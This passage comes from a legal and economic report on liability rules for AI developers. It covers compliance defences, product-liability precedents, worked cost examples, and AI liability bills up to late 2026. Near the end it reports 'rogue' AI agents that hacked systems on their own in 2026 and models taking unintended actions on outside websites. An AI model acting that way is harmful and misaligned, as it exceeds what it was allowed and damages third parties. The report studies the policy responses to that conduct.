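Rights holders can object to lower damages for careful developers on the ground that full damages are what make developers buy licences. A developer will not pay $500 for a licence if the expected cost of copying the work without one is $100. In the New York case, news organisations argue that OpenAI and Microsoft want to be free to copy whole articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). A cap on damages for developers that had cleared most of their data would work like a compulsory licence for the rest, at a price the owners never agreed to.

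This argument is strong against a low cap. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year licence. The *Bartz* settlement cost Anthropic less than that per book. The argument is weaker against a discount for honest mistakes, as long as the developer still pays at least what a licence would have cost. In the example, paying $5,000 for each of 25,000 mistakes would cost the developer $125 million, leaving it little reason to skip licensing.

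Several deals since 2025 fit the rights holders' account. In May 2025 The New York Times, which was already suing OpenAI, licensed its articles to Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year. That autumn Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio, Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno, and both settlements included licences. However, OpenAI had licensed the Associated Press archive in July 2023, before the Times sued it. Licences also give developers benefits besides legal protection, such as a steady supply of new articles in a convenient format, so liability is probably only part of the reason for these deals.

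Signing licences may weaken a developer's defence for the works it has not licensed. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the Ross ruling as rejecting fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading is broader than the court's summary of its holding, and both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm. But if other courts adopt it, each licence a careful developer buys will help to prove that such a market exists, and therefore that the developer needed licences for the other works too.

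The New York ruling could provide better evidence about what drives licensing. If the judge decides that training on news articles is fair use, developers will no longer need permission to train on them, but they will still want fresh articles and the right to display them. Any later fall in licence prices would roughly indicate how much developers had been paying to avoid lawsuits.

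## Regulatory compliance as a defence in product liability

A compliance defence helps a company that followed the rules but still hurt someone, whereas the regulators' discounts for self-reporting help companies that have broken a rule. Legislatures and courts have tried many versions of the defence, mostly for ordinary products, and these differ in how much liability they leave.

### From evidence of care to immunity

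The usual American rule gives compliance the least weight, treating it only as evidence in the company's favour. A jury can still find a product defective, because courts regard most safety standards as minimums. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a lawnmower whose blades throw up stones. A shield would stop the stones, but suppose regulators don't require one and customers don't understand what it is for. Under the usual rule, the threat of a lawsuit could still lead the manufacturer to fit the shield. If compliance gave complete protection from liability, the manufacturer would have no financial reason to do so.

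The table lists the main forms of protection, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who must prove what | What a compliant company can still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The plaintiff proves a defect or negligence, and the company can cite its compliance in reply | Full damages |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company proves compliance, and the plaintiff must then overcome the presumption that it is not liable | Full damages if the plaintiff succeeds |
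| Bar on punitive damages | The plaintiff proves the case as usual, and the company proves compliance | Full compensation, but nothing on top |
| Damages cap | The same | Compensation up to the cap |
| Affirmative defence | The company proves compliance | Nothing on the claims that the defence covers |
| Full immunity | The plaintiff must show that an exception applies, such as fraud on the regulator | Nothing, unless an exception applies |

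This order is approximate because a very low cap can protect a company more than an affirmative defence that covers few claims. A presumption matters most where a statute restricts how plaintiffs can overcome it, since they always have to prove their case anyway. In Texas, for example, a plaintiff generally has to show that the federal standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information. An affirmative defence and immunity can both reduce damages to zero, but immunity often ends the lawsuit sooner, before the company has to hand over its internal documents.

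### How each form changes the choice of care

In the three-level example, standard care costs $2 million and leaves a 5% risk of a $100 million accident, while high care costs $5 million and leaves a 1% risk. The table shows the developer's expected total cost if it is strictly liable and a regulation requires standard care.

| Rule ($ million) | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
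|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages for everyone | 10 | 7 | 6 | High care |
| Immunity for compliant developers | 10 | 2 | 5 | Standard care |
| $50 million cap for compliant developers | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Standard care |
| $80 million cap for compliant developers | 10 | 6 | 5.8 | High care |
| Ordinary damages for compliant developers, double for others | 20 | 7 | 6 | High care |
| The same, but the developer has only $70 million | 7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | Standard care |

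Immunity has the same effect as a negligence rule under which courts require only the care that the regulation requires. The developer takes standard care and would take high care only if the regulation required it.

A cap has the same effect as a shortage of money, so the developer takes high care only if the cap is above $75 million. If a presumption defeats more than a quarter of claims regardless of how careful the developer was, the developer's average payment per accident also falls below $75 million, and it would take only standard care. A presumption works better if plaintiffs can overcome it more easily when the developer did only the minimum. If plaintiffs succeeded 70% of the time against standard care but only 20% of the time against high care, the developer's total costs would be $5.5 million with standard care and $5.2 million with high care, so it would choose high care.

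Making developers that ignore the standard pay double damages rewards compliance without weakening the incentive to exceed the standard. Barring punitive damages against compliant developers has the same effect if courts would otherwise double the award. Doubling isn't needed in this example, because the developer chooses high care under ordinary damages too, but it becomes useful when victims often fail to collect. If they collected only 20% of the time, ordinary damages would lead the developer to take no care, at a total cost of $2 million. Doubling the damages would raise the cost of taking no care to $4 million, which is more than the $3 million total for standard care.

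The surcharge does not change how much care a developer takes if it cannot pay the surcharge. With only $70 million, the developer chooses standard care, as it would under ordinary strict liability.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Drugs are the most favourable case for a compliance defence, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines each new one before it goes on sale. In 1995 Michigan made drug manufacturers and sellers immune from product liability if the FDA had approved the drug and its label complied with the rules. According to Charles Boyk Law's *Michigan Governor Signs Law Repealing Immunity for Drug Manufacturers*, the only exception was where the FDA had determined that fraud or bribery influenced the approval.

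*The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) uses a hypothetical case to show how Michigan's rule affected patients. A man takes a new painkiller as prescribed and has a heart attack. The manufacturer knew of studies suggesting that the drug quadrupled the risk, fought the FDA's efforts to require a warning and distorted some of the data it gave the agency. In nearly every other state, he could sue the company for failing to warn him. In Michigan, he would first have needed the FDA to find that fraud had influenced the approval, and a patient cannot make the FDA investigate.

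Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024) notes as background that lawsuits elsewhere had made manufacturers pay for serious injuries from FDA-approved drugs. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* says the repeal took effect in February 2024 and probably does not cover earlier injuries. The repeal weakened Michigan's compliance defence but left in place a rebuttable presumption that the manufacturer is not liable, along with caps on damages for non-economic losses such as pain.

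Michigan's experience is weak evidence about whether immunity makes drugs more dangerous, because manufacturers sell the same pills in every state and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan. Cutting the example developer's expected damages by 3% would not change its choice of high care. The immunity probably had more effect on who bore the loss, usually the patient or an insurer, than on drug safety.

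### Approved medical devices

Makers of some medical devices have similar protection nationwide. In 1976, after doctors had linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, to serious infections and several deaths earlier in the decade, Congress introduced federal approval for devices. The same law barred states from adding requirements of their own. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against a New York man who had sued after a heart catheter burst during his operation. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and a verdict for him would in effect have imposed an extra state requirement.

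According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling in that case can defeat negligence and strict liability claims over a device's design, testing, manufacture or label, but only if the claim would require something different from, or additional to, what the FDA required. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaking those requirements, for example by departing from the approved design.

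The protection also depends on how closely the FDA has reviewed the device. Many devices reach the market through a less demanding review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that the Court had earlier allowed state lawsuits over these devices. The Court also refused similar protection to the manufacturer of a brand-name drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), which concerned the drug's warning label.

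Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over the most strictly reviewed devices fell after *Riegel*. They also found evidence supporting the concern that public incident reports attract lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Litigation became more likely as the number of public reports grew, but additional unpublished reports made no difference.

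### How much safety lawsuits add

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products, including drugs and cars. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous. Car makers, for example, began fitting electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, before any regulation required it, because customers wanted it. Regulators also require many precautions already. Lawsuits therefore make a product safer only if they lead to precautions that its maker would not have taken anyway to satisfy customers or regulators.

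Any extra safety also has to be worth the large legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell report that for every dollar victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Many victims would have recovered some of their losses from insurance anyway.

Their evidence comes mainly from three products whose manufacturers faced a surge of lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s. Liability cost the makers of small aircraft $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than it had before the surge. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. A study of cars from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect of liability on deaths. It also looked at five hazards, such as fuel tank explosions in the Ford Pinto, and found that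 liability had sometimes sped up a safety improvement, but that in each case other pressures would eventually have produced it.

The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that these studies measured the effect of moving from negligence to a stricter rule, and did not show how safe products would be if customers could not sue even for negligence, such as a company ignoring the risk that its toasters will catch fire. They also argued that markets and regulators rely partly on lawsuits, which can reveal a danger to customers and embarrass an agency that missed it. Without that information, customers may react too slowly. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Goldberg and Zipursky also value accountability for its own sake, since an injured person can make a company answer for a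 wrong in court but cannot force a regulator to act.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell denied that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They also pointed out that their critics had cited no study finding that product liability reduced accident rates.

That criticism is fair, and the studies give reason to doubt that stricter liability would make a closely regulated product much safer. But they only weakly support immunity, which would also remove negligence claims. Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, who put no market pressure on it. The victim of a chatbot's bad advice is usually a customer, but a company hacked by an AI agent, as in the Hugging Face breach, may have no dealings with the developer.

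### When aircraft makers' liability ended

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this cutoff to study what happens when owners and pilots lose the right to sue. Their final estimate, reported in Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), was that ending liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

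This result reflects how manufacturers' customers behaved, so it is not good evidence that manufacturers do not need the threat of lawsuits. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that pilots flew the exempt planes less often, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The manufacturer had designed and sold each plane at least 18 years before its liability ended, so by then it could do little to change the plane's safety. Similar results are likely only where the user can prevent the harm, as a pilot can by staying on the ground in bad weather. They are unlikely for a product such as a catheter, because the patient can do nothing about a fault in it.

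Liability can also reduce safety by making new products more expensive. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) attributed a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to rising liability costs. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. If something else, such as the recession of the early 1980s, caused part of the slump, liability accounts for less of that increase.

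Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020 and found that devices introduced during and after major litigation were safer than earlier ones, measured partly by the share of reported problems that involved injury or death. The lawsuits may have led companies to design safer products, but bad publicity and closer attention from the FDA could have had the same effect.

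### Effects on innovation

Lawsuits can make new products safer but also reduce how many are introduced. In the same study, manufacturers facing major litigation over a device category were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to market a new device in that category. Their chance of applying in any year fell from about 37% to 22%. Such litigation lasted seven years on average. Other companies in the category also introduced fewer devices, but the decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting did not slow.

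This pattern suggests that companies were delaying products rather than giving up on research. One possible reason is that redesigning a device can look like admitting that the old one was defective. A company facing a lawsuit might therefore postpone a safer version. Such delays would be a serious drawback in AI, where developers can often fix a fault within days.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development in the 1980s. Liability may have encouraged them to look for safer designs. But companies with ambitious new products may pay more for insurance because their products are riskier, so the comparison does not prove that liability caused the spending.

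The evidence that liability harms innovation is clearer in a case where the companies at risk had little control over safety. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. DuPont and other large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, where sales were small compared with the risk of lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patenting of other kinds of implant fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily get materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the decline.

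Congress responded in 1998 by exempting from liability suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. The exemption depended on a company's role, not on whether it had met a safety standard, and it left implant makers liable for their own designs.

These findings are compatible with Tsoy's model of AI providers, in which liability encourages safety investment if it can prevent accidents, but may discourage it otherwise. An implant maker can pay for research into a safer joint, but DuPont could do little about how Vitek used its plastic, so the surest way to avoid being sued was to leave the market.

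A compliance defence may be most useful for products that courts find hard to judge. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that a legal bias against unfamiliar risks would discourage new products that carry such risks, even if they are safer overall. In an experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred older products with known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If a capable regulator has already compared the risks, giving its decision some weight could correct this bias.

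### How drug approval differs from AI oversight

A drug company must persuade the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, generally with results from several rounds of clinical trials. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 2010 the agency's drug centre had about 3,000 employees and an annual budget of $760 million, and that serious violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

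Apart from special cases such as AI in medical devices, AI developers do not go through a similar review. California's SB 53, for example, does not require them to get approval before releasing a model. A developer can therefore comply without any official having tested its model, so its compliance is much weaker evidence of safety than a drug approval. Even under the 510(k) route, which does not protect a manufacturer from state lawsuits, the FDA makes a decision about the particular device.

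General-purpose AI models also differ from drugs as products. The FDA approves a fixed substance for particular uses, and a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Experts also disagree about how to measure its safety, so a regulator would find it harder to set a standard good enough to replace a jury's judgement.

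Drug approval can also miss dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing it. Doctors may discover it only after millions of people have taken the drug, and by then the company's main responsibility is to warn about it. Michigan's immunity weakened the incentive to warn, because approval still protected the company after it learned of a new danger. A safe harbour for AI developers would have the same flaw if it depended only on what they had done before release.

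## What a compliant developer gains under current AI laws and bills

A legislature that wants to reward compliance has to decide what a developer must do to qualify and how much liability the developer will still face. The table compares the main AI liability laws and proposals up to December 2026 and gives the latest recorded step for each. Most are proposals, and Congress has passed none of the federal ones. "Existing law" means the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

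| Measure and latest step | When the developer pays | What compliance changes | What a compliant developer can still owe | Care or paperwork? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI law, in force since January 2026 | It builds or supplies AI for a banned purpose on purpose | No fine for violations it finds through testing or similar checks | Damages under existing law | Mostly care |
| Colorado fault rule, enacted 2026 | It shares the fault in certain discrimination cases | Better conduct lowers its share | Its own share | Care |
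| EU Product Liability Directive, applies from 9 December 2026 | Its defective product harms a person | Avoids one presumption of defect | Full compensation if the product is defective | Safety of the product |
| RISE Act, introduced June 2025 | Existing law | Immunity for errors when professionals use the AI | Damages for recklessness and for other uses | Paperwork |
| Illinois SB 3444, in committee April 2026 | Existing law | Immunity for catastrophic harm | Damages for recklessness and for smaller harms | Mostly paperwork |
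| California SB 813, proposed 2025 | Existing law | A defence for certified models | Damages the defence does not cover | Depends on the certifier |
| White House framework, March 2026 recommendations | Existing law, except for misuse by others | Nothing | Damages for harm other than misuse | Neither |
| AI LEAD Act, introduced September 2025 | Its AI is defective or lacks proper warnings | Avoids a finding of defect based on the violation | Full damages if the AI is defective | Care |
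| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | It breaches a duty of care or its AI is defective | No general shield from state law | Full damages | Care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, announced October 2026 | It lacks reasonable safeguards against hacking | No liability under the bill if safeguards are reasonable | Damages under existing law | Care |
| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | Its agent causes harm, even if it was careful | Nothing | Full damages | Neither, though care prevents accidents |
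| Future of Life Institute model bill, July 2026 | Its model is defective | Testing and safeguards count against a finding of defect | Full damages if the model is defective | Care |

### Immunity for publishing documents

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill introduced by US Senator Cynthia Lummis, covers AI that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the AI's errors if it published a model card and a model specification before release and kept them current. The model card describes the training data, tests, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including hidden text given to it before a user's first question. The developer would also have to tell professionals how the AI is known to fail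 and what it is suitable for.

Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. The developer must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. The protocol summarises matters such as testing, risk thresholds and security, and the developer can redact trade secrets. A developer can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for such models, or by giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

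Documents like these cost far less than making a model safe. Suppose the developer in the three-level example spends $0.1 million on them. The table shows the developer's expected total cost if it publishes them and would otherwise be strictly liable.

| What the documents bring ($ million) | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | High care |
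| Full immunity | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | No care |
| Immunity, unless the developer took no care | 10.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | Standard care |
| Immunity for half of the expected harm | 5.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | Standard care |
| Immunity for a fifth of the expected harm | 8.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | High care |

With full immunity, the developer takes no care, because safety measures cost it money and save it nothing. It spends $100,000 on documents and leaves the victims with an expected loss of $10 million.

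Neither bill goes that far, because neither protects a developer that acted recklessly or caused the harm on purpose. If courts treat releasing an untested model as reckless, the developer takes standard care, as in the third row. But victims would have to prove recklessness, and if they succeeded in fewer than one case in five, taking no care would be cheapest again. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer that never tested its model might be harder to sue than one that tested it, found a danger and released it anyway.

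The RISE Act's immunity also covers only professional use. If ordinary customers use the same model, the developer still pays when it harms them, and the testing it does to protect them also protects doctors' patients. In the example, the developer takes high care if the immunity covers less than 25% of the expected harm, standard care if it covers between 25% and 60%, and no care if it covers more. The bill would probably do little damage to the safety of a general-purpose chatbot, but it could do much more damage to the safety of a diagnostic tool sold only to hospitals.

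The documents also have to be honest, because the bill still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The developer has 30 days to update them after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure. But it loses its immunity only if the missing update causes the harm, and it can avoid having to add new failures by not looking for them. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers, so a vague one can qualify if theirs are vague too.

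According to the bill's findings, unclear liability discourages professionals from using helpful AI, and professionals need better information about these tools to meet their own duties. This case for the bill has some merit. A doctor who can be sued for malpractice has a reason to pay more for a safer tool, and an accurate model card could help the doctor recognise one. The case is weaker if a court decides that the doctor relied on the tool reasonably, because the patient may then have nobody to sue.

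SB 3444 would protect the three-level developer only if its $100 million accident killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The bill's high threshold can also make it worse for marginal deterrence than a flat penalty, because a developer could owe more after reducing the damage. Suppose an AI agent might do $1.5 billion of damage by attacking a power grid, and a containment system would limit the damage to $900 million. A developer that had published its documents and was not reckless would owe nothing without the system but could owe $900 million with it.

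OpenAI testified for the Illinois bill, arguing that inconsistent state rules create friction without doing much for safety. Anthropic opposed it. Weil told Politico that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, said that 90% of Illinois residents polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though a question about exemptions in general is weak evidence of what people think of conditional ones. The sponsor, Bill Cunningham, conceded in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

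### Protection for testing, certification or neither

Texas rewards companies for looking for violations of its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The act bans developing or supplying AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and fines can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. A company has a defence if it discovers the violation through red-teaming or other testing, through feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar one.

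A company no longer increases its liability for these fines by searching for its own violations. The defence is more generous than the composite regime that Arlen and Kraakman proposed, because a company that finds a violation in one of these ways pays no fine. But it matters in few cases, because the law penalises only intentional conduct, and a developer that trains a model carelessly does not break it. The defence is most useful to a company whose employees broke the law without management's knowledge. It does not stop an injured user from suing for negligence or over a defective product.

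According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, other states have proposed safe harbours for companies that follow NIST's framework. The framework is a poor test of compliance because NIST designed it as voluntary guidance that companies adapt to their own circumstances, so two developers can both follow it and take very different amounts of care.

California's SB 813, in its original form, would have let private organisations approved by the state certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence if the model later injured someone or damaged property. As with immunity for meeting a regulation, the three-level developer would take only as much care as the certificate required. Supporters hoped that specialist certifiers would keep up with the technology better than a government agency could, but developers might choose the most lenient certifier.

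The White House's March 2026 framework would protect developers without requiring anything in return. According to The Fulcrum, it recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. It also calls for a single national standard for AI. The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

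Someone might favour the rule on misuse because of cases like Ramakrishnan's programming tutor, which its developer could make safer only by making it teach less well. But the rule would also cover a developer that kept ignoring reports of criminals using its model. A court applying negligence law could treat these two developers differently. If all of the three-level developer's expected harm came from misuse, the rule would make taking no care the cheapest choice, and the developer would not even have to publish a document.

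### Bills that treat AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to settle whether AI is a product by defining it as one in the *AI LEAD Act*. Under the bill, developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and AI systems that were unreasonably dangerous when deployed, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Hawley argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should also be able to sue the maker of a harmful chatbot.

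The bill doesn't prescribe steps for developers to take, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, so a developer can't escape liability by completing a checklist. It could also lose a case by breaking another safety law, because the bill treats such violations as defects, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Taking care helps a developer mainly under the test for defective design. A plaintiff can point to a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm, which is harder to do if the developer has already adopted the safer design.

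National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the bill also lets a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. A business that builds on a poorly funded developer's model may therefore have to pay in the developer's place, so it has a reason to choose a developer that can afford to cover its own mistakes. This reduces the judgment-proof problem without requiring anyone to buy insurance.

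The Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology design, supports the AI LEAD Act because the bill would put responsibility on the companies that design AI systems. The White House's warning about open-ended liability is consistent with the main argument against the bill. A jury can compare two car seats fairly easily, but it may struggle to decide whether training a model differently would have prevented one bad answer without making millions of others worse.

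Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. It would impose a duty of care on developers and allow claims for strict liability and broken warranties. Two years after enactment, it would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Blackburn wanted a single federal rulebook, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks many state AI laws could survive and advises clients to keep their state compliance programmes. If they do survive, a developer could follow the federal rules and still owe penalties or damages under state law. This would protect people in states with stricter rules, but it would also leave developers with the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI complained about in Illinois.

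The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, offers to state legislatures. Under it, following a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability". But careful developers would still have plenty of evidence to offer in their defense. A court deciding whether a model is defective must consider whether people could control it in practice, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and how well the developer tested it before release. For example, the court would ask whether the red team had enough independence, time and access to find foreseeable failures. It would also ask whether an operator could have used the stop button in time, since a button that operators cannot actually use does not rule out a defect.

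Having a court judge a developer's testing rewards care more directly than a safe harbour does. A certificate alone helps the developer little, but the developer can show the court the tests behind it. The drawback is that a developer cannot know before a lawsuit whether a court will find its testing good enough, and a small developer may find that uncertainty harder to bear than a large one.

The bill would also require developers to preserve logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume that the facts they would have covered were unfavorable to the developer, without first finding that the developer had meant to hide anything.

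Other parts of the bill are harder on careful developers. The bill applies to any harm that occurs after it takes effect, even if the model was released years earlier. Liability for weights that a developer has already published would come too late to influence their release. A developer also generally remains responsible if someone else removes its model's safety training, provided the developer should have known that publishing the weights would make this possible. This gives developers a strong reason to think hard before publishing weights, but it could also deter them from publishing models whose benefits outweigh their risks.

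### Shared fault and Colorado's rule

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm would be jointly and severally liable. Developers could not use contracts to make smaller businesses cover the developers' damages, a practice the institute says is routine. A developer could claim contributions from the other liable parties, but a careful developer would lose its advantage if the deployer had little money, as in the earlier example.

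Colorado's 2026 law divides liability according to relative fault in certain discrimination cases. Suppose an employer uses a developer's software to reject older applicants, ignoring the developer's instructions. The employer would bear most of the fault, and the developer would owe only for its own part, such as failing to test for age bias.

In the earlier $100 million example, the careful developer keeps its full advantage under this rule, however much the deployer can pay. But if the deployer had only $20 million, the victim would collect that plus $10 million from the careful developer, leaving $70 million unpaid. Whether better incentives justify that shortfall depends partly on how often deployers are insolvent, and large employers, banks and insurers usually aren't.

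### The push for liability after the rogue-agent hacks

The attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 revealed a weakness in existing law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable". Weil's article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), calls for changes that would make companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

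The Trump administration is more hopeful about existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". His statement is compatible with the March framework if creators pay for damage their agents cause on their own but not for damage criminals cause with them. However, Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. If existing law is too weak to make anyone pay, relying on it effectively gives developers immunity.

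On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on outside websites, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay and did not offer lighter treatment to companies that came forward. A developer that had found a hidden failure would learn that staying silent could bring worse consequences than before, but not how much worse, or whether reporting would bring milder ones.

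Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October. Hawley had earlier said it would cover reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives a lower threshold for developers, who would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not add reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage.

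A careful developer would gain a lot under this bill, since reasonable safeguards would free it from liability for the hack. The words "should have known" also mean a developer could not avoid liability by never testing the agent. The test for operators is weaker in this respect, because an operator that pays no attention to its agent may not know enough to be liable. Murphy said executives might go to prison, and that prospect could influence a company whose assets would not cover the damage. But the threat of prison, combined with a vague standard, might also make developers withhold useful security tools.

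Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October. It would make developers pay for harm caused by their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties have the most to gain from strict liability, since contracts and competition do little to protect them. Compliance by itself would gain the developer nothing, but high care would remain the cheapest choice in the three-level example as long as the developer could afford the damages.

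At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He also thought state tort law was flexible enough to handle many new cases. Several Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. That concern applies more to rules that slow every release than to damages a developer can avoid by being careful.

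The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute argues in its summary (2026) that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence. The bill's approach to catastrophic harm is nearly the opposite of SB 3444's. The difference would matter most for disasters that cost a few billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay for. The model bill would add much less deterrence against a trillion-dollar disaster, because the developer could pay only a small part of the damages.

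### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats breaking the rules and following them differently. A court must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. For example, someone whom a chatbot had driven to self-harm could not rely on a missing copyright summary, because the summary isn't meant to prevent self-harm. The court must also presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

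Under the EU Product Liability Directive, following the rules gives a company no general defence. The court takes safety requirements into account, but it can still find that a compliant product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The nearest thing to a compliance defence applies only where a legal requirement itself caused the defect.

A developer that meets the safety rules is therefore harder to sue, but it must still pay if its product turns out to be defective. Whether it does more than the rules require depends on how often victims win without the presumption. If the rules required standard care, the three-level developer would take high care only if victims recovered more than 75% of the time. The directive makes recovery more likely, because a court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account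 is probably right.

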